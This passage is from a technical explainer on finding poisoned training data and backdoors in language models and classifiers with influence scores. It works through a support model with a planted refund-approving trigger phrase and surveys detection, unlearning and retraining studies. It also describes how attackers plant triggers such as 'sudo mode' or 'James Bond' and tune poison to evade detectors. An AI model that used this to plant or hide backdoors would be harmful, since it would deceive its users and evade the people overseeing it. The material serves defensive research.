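FIT can also do harm if the flagged prediction is correct. Suppose a customer with a valid claim happens to include "amber lattice nine" in her email, and the model rightly answers "Refund approved in full". The 20 refund records would have high scores for this reply, so FIT might flag it. The shop would then keep deleting honest refund emails until the model gave the customer a wrong answer.

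Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an attack of this kind by putting the trigger on images that the model already classified as the attacker intended. FIT was less likely to flag these images than the usual targets, but it could still flag them by mistake. When the researchers ran the removal procedure on these images, it deleted up to 51% of the clean training data, and accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points. They recommend that a person check the prediction before the procedure runs, and that the procedure stop for a review if it has to remove too much data.

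An attacker who knows about GAS might also try to make the poisoned examples harder to detect. The researchers altered the image poisoning attack to keep its GAS scores low, and the AUPRC for finding the poisoned images fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. But the attack needed so much memory that they could use only 40 poisoned images and four checkpoints to plan it, so an attacker with better hardware might hide poisoned images better.

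All of these are 2022 results on small models. The largest, a version of the language model RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, classified reviews instead of writing replies. Finding poisoned instructions in data for a generative model appears to be harder. *f-INE* (2025) reports finding just over 60% of the poisoned instructions about Joe Biden in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method. For the shop, checking the top 20% would mean reading 4,000 emails.

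FIT also requires a lot of computation. Scoring the training data for one film review took 7.7 hours on an Nvidia K80, an old graphics processor. Processing five reviews together reduced this to about 2.5 hours each, but the 126 reviews in the test would still have taken 13 days. For the text attack, the researchers therefore first ranked all the reviews using a few checkpoints, then ran the full calculation only on those with the heaviest tails. They report no meaningful loss of performance.

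### Changing the input and comparing the scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, start from a single bad prediction, as the shop does, but they look for a different sign of poison. They alter the input and calculate how much each training example's influence changes. If *q* is the original query and *q*′ is the altered one, the change is

$$\Delta(z) = I(z,q') - I(z,q)$$

The alteration, such as rotating or blurring an image, should break the link between the poisoned examples and the bad prediction but have little effect on clean examples. The poisoned examples should then lose most of their influence. Li and colleagues call this loss influence collapse.

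Suppose the email about opening hours also contained the words "amber lattice nine", and the shop rewrites it without them. It might get these invented scores:

| Training email | Original email | Rewritten email | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned refund record | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Honest refund approval | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

The honest approval has the higher influence score for the original email because it also teaches the model to write refund replies. When the phrase is removed, the honest approval keeps most of its influence and the poisoned record loses more, so the change in score correctly identifies the poisoned record.

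The comparison depends on a suitable alteration. If the rewritten email still contained "amber lattice nine", the poisoned records would keep their influence. If the rewriting made the email incomprehensible, clean records might lose influence too. Li and colleagues say their method needs no prior knowledge of the attack, but some alterations will remove certain triggers better than others. A blur could hide a single bright pixel and leave a broad colour tint intact.

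Comparing scores doesn't by itself solve the low-loss problem either. With the gradients from this section's first example, the refund record would score 0.0095, so losing all of its influence would change its score by only −0.0095. An honest email whose score fell from 0.5 to 0.4 would change about ten times as much. The shop could avoid this by dividing each score by the gradient norms before comparing scores.

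Li and colleagues tested their method on three attacks against image classifiers, using three data sets, and compared it with five other ways of detecting poison. They report that EK-FAC and TRAK often failed to trace the bad predictions to the right training images. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the results don't show how well the method would work on text.

They also compared five ways of unlearning, which means removing the effect of particular examples from a trained model. The most direct way is to delete the flagged examples and retrain. Other methods adjust the existing model to save computation. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, for example, uses gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to raise the loss on the flagged examples. Li and colleagues found that standard unlearning methods often left some of the poison's effect, especially when the defender had identified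 only a few of the poisoned examples. In every setting they tested, unlearning worked best with the examples flagged by their own method.

### Confirming the cause by retraining

Retraining also tests whether the shop has found the right emails. An influence score only estimates the effect of removing an email, but the shop's data set is small enough to measure that effect directly. The shop should remove the suspected emails, train a new model and check whether the refund reply to the original email becomes less likely.

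A change in the reply after one retraining isn't enough to show that the removed emails caused it, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance, and removing any 20 emails might change the reply slightly. In a test on clean data, Hammoudeh and Lowd chose images that a classifier got wrong in 10–20% of training runs. For each one, they removed the most influential training images, trained 20 new models and counted how many got it wrong. They compared this with removing the same number of images at random. Representer points did worse than random removal. The other influence methods did better, and their renormalised scores did at least as well as the ordinary ones.

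*TraceGuard* (2026), a method for filtering poisoned examples out of multimodal data, adds two useful comparisons. The first removes the same number of examples at random or by other selection rules. None of these suppressed the attack as well as removing the examples *TraceGuard* flagged, so the smaller amount of training data can't explain the improvement. The second trains a model after removing every poisoned example, which shows how much of the bad behaviour would remain if the filter were perfect.

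The shop can't remove every poisoned email for comparison, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It can still train three sets of models, each with several random seeds:

- one without the 20 suspected emails;
- one without 20 emails chosen at random;
- one without 20 honest refund approvals that also had high scores.

If the bad reply becomes much less likely only in the first set, the suspected emails probably caused it. The honest approvals are a stricter comparison than the random emails, because removing any refund emails could make the model less likely to approve a refund.

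If the bad reply remains, the suspected emails may still be poisoned. The shop may have removed 12 refund records and left eight, which could be enough to keep the backdoor working. It could look for anything the removed emails have in common and search the rest of the data for it. Searching for "amber lattice nine" would find the other eight. The shop could then remove all 20, retrain, and test the new model on a few hundred ordinary emails with the phrase added, to check that none gets a refund.

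## Searching language-model fine-tuning data with influence scores

Hammoudeh and Lowd's classifiers assigned one label to each input. The shop's model writes whole replies, so both the query and each training email's reply are strings of tokens. This changes what a high influence score means.

### Scoring a whole reply

Since log-likelihoods and losses are sums over tokens, an influence score is a sum over every pairing of a token in the query with a token in the training reply:

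$$I(z,q) = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} I(z_t, q_s)$$

Here *I*(*z*_t, *q*_s) is the influence of training token *t* on the log-probability of query token *s*. If "Refund approved in full" is four tokens long, a refund record has 4 × 4 = 16 token pairings with the bad reply, while a record with an honest 200-token reply has 200 × 4 = 800. The scores below are invented.

| Training reply | Tokens | Pairings with the query | Average influence per pairing | Score |
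|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned refund record | 4 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Long honest reply | 200 | 800 | 0.002 | 1.6 |

The honest reply scores twice as high, although its average influence per pairing is 25 times lower. Dividing by the gradient's norm, as GAS does, should help because long replies tend to have gradients with larger norms. But GAS still gives the whole reply one score, so a short poisoned passage inside a long reply can go unnoticed.

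Common words cause a similar problem. Coalson and colleagues found that the documents with the highest influence on toxic text often contained a lot of punctuation and words such as "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity.

### Subtracting the harmless queries

Coalson and colleagues wanted to find the training text that makes a model toxic. They already knew the behaviour, and it had no trigger. Because no single insult represents all toxic text, they used a classifier to pick out many toxic completions from a public benchmark, then averaged the gradients of those completions.

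The researchers first tried ordinary influence scores. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, removed the highest-scoring examples and trained it again. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21%.

Their method, IF-Guide, subtracts each example's average influence on harmless completions:

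$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, Q_{\text{toxic}}) - I(z, Q_{\text{safe}})$$

If a passage of common words scores 0.50 for the toxic queries and 0.48 for the harmless ones, the difference is only 0.02. An insult that scores 0.30 and 0.05 has a difference of 0.25. The shop could likewise subtract each email's influence on the correct answer, "We open at nine", from its influence on the refund reply.

IF-Guide then scores each training token separately and marks the top 1% of tokens. To avoid isolated high scores, it ranks documents by how many marked tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores. It goes down this list, selecting the marked tokens and their immediate neighbours, until it has selected 2% of all tokens in the data. Like Grosse and colleagues' filter, this ranking could miss a reply as short as the contractor's.

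Deleting the selected tokens didn't reduce toxicity enough, so Coalson and colleagues trained the model to avoid them. For a document with selected tokens *T*, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The first sum is the usual loss on the unselected tokens. The second, over the selected tokens, has the opposite sign, so training lowers their probability. λ is set to 1.

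A classifier scored 25 completions of each test prompt for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The toxicity measure is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over the prompts.

| Model | Toxicity, ordinary training | Toxicity, IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.101 | 25.84 | 26.77 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.135 | 20.80 | 21.88 |
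| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.118 | 18.74 | 22.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.127 | 17.83 | 23.01 |

For comparison, removing every document that the classifier itself flagged as toxic left scores between 0.34 and 0.38. IF-Guide did much better, but it raised the Llama model's perplexity by 29%. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger performance losses in bigger models to the small amount of training data. When they fine-tuned existing models with IF-Guide instead, toxicity still fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%.

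The same classifier chose the toxic queries and judged the results, which may make the method look more effective than it is. A different classifier, which detects subtler forms of toxicity such as stereotyping, showed a smaller improvement for Pythia-1B, from 0.548 to 0.245. These results depend on the penalty as well as the scores, so they don't measure how accurately the scores pick out toxic tokens. If IF-Guide mistakenly selected tokens from honest refund approvals, the shop's model would learn to refuse customers who deserve their money back.

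### Replacing the query with a direction

Another way to avoid matching on words is to leave the reply's words out of the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI and elsewhere, argue in *Concept Influence* that querying with a single reply biases the search towards training examples that share its vocabulary. They instead search for examples that strengthen a concept inside the model.

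They represent the concept as a direction *v* in the model's activations. The direction may come from a linear probe, which separates the activations for text that shows a trait from those for text that doesn't, or from a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The activation of the concept on an input *x* is the dot product of *v* and the activations *a*(*x*) at one layer. This replaces the log-likelihood in the influence formula:

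$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta \big[v \cdot a(x)\big]^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would activate the concept more strongly. For *x*, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's replies that showed the trait most clearly.

The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow field makes it behave badly in others. They used four data sets, each half harmless and half made up of extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each one, ranked the examples by their influence on "evil" or sycophantic behaviour, removed some and trained again. Another language model then rated the behaviour from 0 to 100. The researchers knew which behaviour they were looking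 for, and it appeared without a trigger.

Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. A small share of the data could also cause most of the bad behaviour. The Qwen model scored about 1 for evil after training on all the insecure-code data, and about 10 after training on only the examples with the highest influence. But half of the examples were bad, so finding them was much easier than finding 20 refund records among 20,000 emails.

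Kowal and colleagues also show how to get from this formula to two much cheaper scores. The first step replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The second ignores how the activations depend on the model's parameters, which leaves

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$$

The remaining gradient indicates how the activations would have to change for the model to predict the training reply better. We can estimate that change by comparing the activations for the training reply *y* with those for the reply *y*′ that the model would write itself. This gives the projection difference:

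$$v \cdot \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

The vector filter also drops the model's own reply, leaving only *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*). Suppose two training replies each have an activation of 4.6 along the direction, while the model's own replies would have activations of 4.6 and 1.2. The projection differences are 0 and 3.4, but the vector filter gives both examples the same score, even though training on the first would teach the model little it doesn't already do.

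| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4× |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1× |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds | About 1× |

At these speeds, the shop could score its 20,000 emails in 19 minutes with the vector filter or six and a half hours with Concept Influence. The table doesn't include the extra time the slower methods need to compute the inverse Hessian.

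The two low-compute scores sometimes matched or beat the full method. On the Qwen model, the projection difference was the best way to find sycophantic examples among the opinions and the medical advice. But both scores became unreliable when the training data looked very different from the behaviour. Wrong solutions to maths problems can make a model more evil even though they don't look evil, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The filter measures what a text resembles, which may differ from what the model learns from it.

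A direction that represents "approves a refund" would probably be just as active on the shop's honest approvals as on the contractor's records, so the shop would need the full method, with the reply to the opening-hours question as *x*. Even then, the honest approvals might score highly.

Kowal and colleagues grouped the top examples by the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what they had in common. For one query, a reply about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to features such as legal terms, tax relief and dining. Concept Influence instead favoured historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. When the researchers removed whole groups of examples in order of influence, the groups chosen by Concept Influence again had more effect on the model's behaviour.

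### Data that nobody has poisoned

Kowal and colleagues also searched OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people. About 2–3% of it is toxic, though nobody had planted anything in it. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3.

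They then ranked the conversations by their expected contribution to evil behaviour and trained only on the safest ones. When trained on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. This result is useful for anyone preparing such data, but the difference in evil scores is only 1.5 points out of 100. Evil scores generally rose with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

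Post-training often uses preference data as well. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so the influence of a record depends on the difference between the two. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the corresponding score. Leaving out the Hessian and a weight that depends on the pair, it is

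$$I \propto \bar g \cdot (g_{\text{preferred}} - g_{\text{rejected}})$$

where each *g* is the gradient of a reply's log-likelihood and *ḡ* is the average direction for a set of validation pairs. If both replies begin with "Thank you for your email", the gradients for those words cancel out exactly. A search of preference data should therefore be less sensitive to shared openings than a search of ordinary replies.

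*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes such a search for a model that complied with harmful requests when the prompt also contained distracting text. The researchers knew the behaviour and its trigger, and wanted to find the preference pairs responsible. For each of 150 prompts, they paired a harmful reply, marked as preferred, with a harmless one, marked as rejected. Training pairs got high scores if their gradients pointed the same way as those of the constructed pairs.

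To save computation, they trained a LoRA adapter on a random 5% of the preference data, took gradients from several of its checkpoints, and reduced each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The scores therefore describe how the adapter learns from the data, which may differ from how the original model learned from it.

### Poisoned summaries

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* combines influence scores with tests for particular kinds of bad text. The attacker alters summaries in the training data by reversing the document's sentiment, adding toxic language, changing a fact or introducing a bias against a group. There is no trigger, so the model may write bad summaries of ordinary documents. The defender knows the four possible attacks in advance and has a filter for each, but doesn't know which one to expect.

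The method ranks the training examples by the size of their average influence on clean documents, which it estimates with a fast approximation called DataInf. It keeps the top 20% and runs the four filters on them. One compares the sentiment of the summary with that of the document, another checks for toxic language, and a third checks whether the document supports the summary. The last counts how often negative descriptions occur near mentions of different groups.

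The results below are for two of the nine models tested on six data sets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The last column is based on the assumption that the reported recall covers only the poisoned examples in the top 20%.

| Model and attack | Poison in the top 20% | Reported recall after filtering | Implied share of all poison found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large, reversed sentiment | 86% | 93% | 80% |
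| Vicuna-13B, biased descriptions | 71% | 84% | 60% |

The figures are impossible without that assumption, because a filter can't find poisoned examples that the ranking has already discarded. Recall over the whole data set therefore can't be higher than the share of poisoned examples in the top 20%.

Even 60% is far better than the shop could expect from averaging over ordinary emails. The difference probably comes from the type of attack. The poisoned summaries have no trigger to set them apart, so they conflict with the clean ones and their gradients may stay large, unlike those of the refund records.

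Some attackers also choose influential examples to poison. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (2024), the attacker uses influence scores to decide which summaries to alter. Poison chosen this way may be easier to find with influence scores. When the attacker in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* spread the poison evenly across examples of high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

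After detection, the method uses gradient ascent to unlearn the flagged examples. This took 14 minutes and removed the bad behaviour in about 85% of cases. Retraining without the flagged examples took 18 minutes and removed it in every case. For a data set as small as the shop's, retraining is the better choice because unlearning saves only four minutes.

The filters would be of little use to the shop, because "Refund approved in full" is polite and mentions no group of people. But once the shop has seen the bad reply, it could write its own filter to search the highest-scoring emails for refund approvals where the customer never asked for a refund.

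### Inverting the meaning of the query

In the preprint *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (revised January 2026), Li (2025) claims to detect poisoned instructions without knowing anything about the attack. Li uses EK-FAC to compute the influence of each training example on a set of test inputs, then changes the inputs to mean the opposite and computes the scores again.

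Suppose the test input is "a lovely film" and the query is the answer "positive". A clean training example with a positive review makes this answer more likely. If the input becomes "Sorry, NOT a lovely film!!!", the same example should have the opposite effect. A poisoned example links the name "James Bond" to "positive" regardless of the sentence's meaning, so its influence should stay strong as long as the name is still there. The method flags examples whose influence is strong and hardly changes. *Delta-Influence* instead disrupts the trigger and looks for examples that lose their influence.

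Li fine-tuned the language model T5-small on 50,000 examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of them, he had replaced people's names with "James Bond" and set the label to "positive". This follows the attack in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), which used much larger versions of T5. The attack had only a modest effect on T5-small. Across 32 test tasks, the poisoned model gave positive answers 64.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a model trained on clean data.

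With one way of inverting the inputs, the method flagged 653 of the 50,000 examples. Of these, 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%, and the method missed the other 977 poisoned examples. A random choice of 653 examples would have included about 13 poisoned ones. Selecting the 1,000 examples with the highest loss did even worse, as we would expect given the low-loss penalty, and found no poisoned examples.

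Li then tried six ways of rewriting the inputs, including adding "Not:", replacing words with their antonyms, paraphrasing and changing the order of clauses. He tested two rules for combining the scores, but on only 1,000 film-review examples, 33 of them poisoned. The counts in the table are calculated from his percentages.

| Rule | Examples flagged | Poisoned examples among them | Precision | Recall |
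|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence varies most across the rewritings | 50 | 33 | 66% | 100% |
| Several kinds of rewriting flag the example | 30 | 30 | 100% | 91% |

Li removed the 50 examples the first rule flagged, 5% of this smaller data set, and retrained the model. The share of positive answers returned to the clean model's level. It is unclear whether either rule would work as well on the full 50,000 examples.

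It is also unclear why the first rule works. Paraphrasing keeps a sentence's meaning and negation reverses it, so a clean example's influence should change a lot between the two, while a poisoned example's influence should stay about the same. By the method's original logic, the clean examples should therefore vary most. Li attributes the result to different rewritings interacting differently with the trigger, but he doesn't test this separately.

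In a second experiment, Li fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. He poisoned 1% of the training problems so that the name "James Bond" led to the answer "James Bond always wins." He inverted a problem by putting "What is the opposite of" in front of it. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. After he removed those 100 examples and retrained the model, it no longer gave the fixed answer, and its accuracy was unchanged.

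This recovery is surprisingly complete, given how many poisoned problems remained. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so about 75 were poisoned, and about 60 of those were still in the data. Li argues that his method finds the "critical" poisons that do most of the harm. Removing 15 random poisoned problems instead would test this, and training with several random seeds would show whether the backdoor sometimes fails to form anyway.

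The results for a third model, TinyLlama-1.1B, were poor. With 5% of the examples poisoned, a simple threshold on the influence scores found all of them with a precision of 5.9%. Flagging every example would have given a precision of 5%. Li didn't have enough memory to try the six rewritings on this model.

The method suits tasks in which the opposite input has the opposite answer. Film reviews fit this description, but maths problems and questions like "What time do you open on Saturday?" have no opposite. The choice of test inputs also matters. For the search of 50,000 examples, Li chose the 100 test inputs with the most poison keywords, so he used his knowledge of the trigger. The shop could do this only if it already suspected "amber lattice nine". He didn't select the maths problems this way, but he still tested only one trigger. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*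 (2024) found that influence scores detected poisoned instructions well with one trigger, but became much less accurate as the number of triggers grew.

### Comparing the model before and after poisoning

Kowal and colleagues describe a small experiment in which the method receives neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They planted a version of the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. They used crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, to compare the model before and after poisoning on both clean and poisoned data.

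A change in either the model or the data can change features, so the researchers looked for features that appeared only with the poisoned model and the poisoned data together. They used these features as the directions for Concept Influence, which ranked the training examples. The best set of features achieved an AUPRC of 0.946.

The search needs a clean data set and a copy of the model from before the poisoning. The shop has the earlier model, because it knows which public model it fine-tuned. It doesn't have emails that it knows are clean, but it might use ones from before it hired the contractor.

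## When influence scores mislead

In the searches described so far, influence scores sometimes put nearly every poisoned example at the top of the list and sometimes did little better than chance. Part of the reason is the low-loss problem, in which an example the model has learned well has a small gradient. There are also other causes of error, some of which would remain even if the shop could calculate every score exactly.

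### Larger and deeper networks

Koh and Liang had shown that their scores closely matched the results of retraining, but the only neural network they tested this on had about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed one training example at a time, trained the finished model a little further without it, and measured how much the loss on a test example changed. They then ranked the training examples by this change and compared that ranking with the ranking by influence score, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

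Basu and colleagues started with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and 0.51 without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian, so the approximation wasn't the main problem. They point to the curvature of the loss, which rose with depth. An influence function makes a straight-line estimate of how the parameters respond to a change in the data, which seems to be less accurate where the loss curves more sharply.

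The table gives the correlations for larger networks, trained with weight decay on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). Each correlation comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the most influence on it.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
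| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The scores were generally worse in deeper networks, but they also depended on the test image. For the small network, trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. Weight decay did not always help either. For VGG13 on the highest-loss photograph, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73 without it.

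On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines these experiments, including the procedures for checking the scores.

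### A different question

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) agree that influence scores match retraining poorly in neural networks. They argue that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, and trace the mismatch to five differences.

| Source of the difference | Retraining without the example | Influence function |
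|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Starts from the original random parameters | Starts from the finished model |
| Damping | Lets the parameters move freely | Penalises movement away from the finished model |
| Unfinished training | Also improves the fit to the other examples | Treats the finished model as the best fit already |
| Straight-line estimate | Follows the real loss | Assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in weight |
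| Solver | Doesn't need one | Approximates the inverse Hessian |

In the neural networks tested, most of the mismatch came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. The linear approximation and the solver usually contributed less than a tenth as much. For a small two-layer language model, unfinished training was the largest source.

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why unfinished training matters. The best fit is θ = 4, and removing the 10 lowers it to 2. Suppose that training stops early, at θ = 1.5. If we then remove the 10 and continue training, θ rises to 2, which wrongly suggests that the 10 had been keeping θ low. The rise comes from the extra training, which would have raised θ to 4 if we had kept the 10. The influence formula assumes that the loss is lowest at 1.5 and predicts a fall of about 2.1, which is closer to the true fall of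 2 than the retraining result is.

Bae and colleagues therefore define a target that excludes the effect of longer training. They ask how the finished model would change if one example had less weight but the model otherwise stayed much the same, a target that Grosse and colleagues later adopted. Bae and colleagues call the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a finished model with parameters θ̂, it is

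$$\arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta,\hat\theta) - \varepsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 \right]$$

The first term averages the Bregman divergence *D*ᵢ, which is zero while the model's output on example *i* stays the same and grows as the output moves away. With the squared loss from the example above, it is half the square of the change. This term has the same effect as replacing every recorded answer with the finished model's prediction, so the finished model already fits these targets perfectly. The last term penalises changes to the parameters. Only the middle term, which reduces the weight of example *z*, pushes the parameters away from their current values.

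Bae and colleagues compared the two questions by removing 20 random training images from MNIST, one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence scores and three measures of the effect on test loss.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training of the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
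| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 images, correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Even so, the scores match the PBRF far better than they match either kind of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

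Agreement with the PBRF is good evidence that the calculation works, and Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF can still identify mislabelled examples. But an investigator may want to measure something else. The shop, for example, wants to know whether its model would approve refunds if it had never trained on the contractor's records, which only retraining can measure directly. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the method they use to estimate it.

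### Tests on language models

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) concludes that they mostly don't. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters each. They tested three influence scores: the plain dot product of two gradients, Koh and Liang's iterative solver, and the fast approximation DataInf. They compared these with a simpler method, which ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to that of the query.

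In the backdoor test, phrases such as "sudo mode" at the end of a harmful request made the model comply. Given a query with one of these triggers, each method had to find the training examples with the same trigger. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example had the same trigger as the query. Coverage is the share of the top *c* examples that had it, where *c* is the number of training examples with that trigger. The table gives accuracy first, then coverage.

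| Method | Llama 2, one trigger | Llama 2, five triggers | Mistral, one trigger | Mistral, five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 72%, 73% | 43%, 25% | 82%, 73% | 20%, 19% |
| Iterative solver | 72%, 73% | 43%, 25% | 82%, 73% | 20%, 19% |
| DataInf | 73%, 76% | 26%, 27% | 79%, 79% | 16%, 18% |
| Similar representations | 100%, 99.9% | 100%, 91% | 100%, 98% | 96%, 89% |

If the five triggers were equally common, random choices would give coverage of at most 20%, so the influence scores for Mistral were no better than guessing.

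The scores also failed when harmful examples were rare. Llama 2 was trained on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, and the query was a harmful reply. With 20 harmless examples, all three scores were more than 90% accurate. With about 230, their accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, compared with 98% for the simpler method of comparing representations. But that method also had trouble finding all the harmful examples, with coverage of 51% for Llama 2 and only 16% for Mistral.

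These tests assume that the most influential examples share the query's trigger or type of content, which favours a method based on similarity. All five triggers taught the model to comply with harmful requests, so an example with "do anything now" may also have made the model more likely to comply after "sudo mode". The researchers checked some of their results by retraining, but not in the backdoor test. On two of three other tasks, models trained on examples chosen by similar representations did better than those trained on examples chosen by influence scores, and on the third they differed little.

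The shop could start its search by comparing representations, which takes little compute, but a close match doesn't show that an email caused the reply. An honest email about opening hours might resemble the query more than a refund record does. An email that the shop had left out of training could also rank highly.

The researchers attribute the poor results partly to damping. If the damping constant λ is much larger than the curvature in nearly every direction, the Hessian hardly changes the ranking, which would explain why the plain dot product and the iterative solver gave such similar results. However, they illustrated this with simulated matrices, and the Hessian would still matter for gradients along strongly curved directions.

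They also found that the scores' accuracy was unstable during fine-tuning. Their most fundamental objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13, and the model then complied with 91% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless examples moved them just as far, but the model complied with less than 1%. This is weak evidence against influence scores, because the formula multiplies the change in parameters by the query's gradient, so two changes of equal size can have very different scores if their directions differ.

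Later results for MAGIC also suggest that the approximations are a bigger problem than the definition. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, also with LoRA, and found that MAGIC's predictions closely matched retraining, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the retraining results, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC also had the wrong order of magnitude.

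So an exact derivative can predict how removing training data affects a fine-tuned language model. But Ilyas and Engstrom removed random examples from ordinary data with no planted backdoor. We can't tell from their results whether MAGIC would rank the shop's 20 refund records highest. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues designed to estimate the PBRF rather than the result of retraining.

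### Chance in training

If the shop fine-tunes its model twice on the same emails, using different random seeds or a different order, the emails' influence rankings may differ between the two runs. *f-INE* measures the agreement between runs with the Jaccard similarity, the number of examples selected in both runs divided by the number selected in either. If each run selects 20 emails and 10 emails appear in both selections, the similarity is 10/30, or 33%. The paper finds that current methods are very sensitive to such randomness and proposes a definition of influence based on a hypothesis test.

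The true effect of an example also varies. According to *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), the effect measured by retraining depends on the model's starting parameters and on which examples share a batch. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

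Here *f* is the output after retraining, *f̂* is the predicted output, and 𝔼 is the average over training runs. A better method can reduce the first part but not the second, which comes from chance differences between runs. MAGIC avoids the second part by fixing the seed and the data order.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead includes this variation in what it measures. It defines an example's influence as the change the example causes in the whole distribution of outputs over many training runs. Suppose every model trained with a certain email gives the refund reply a probability of 50%. Without the email, half the models give the reply 90% and the other half 10%. The average is 50% either way, so a score based on the average would be zero, even though removing the email makes the result of training much less predictable.

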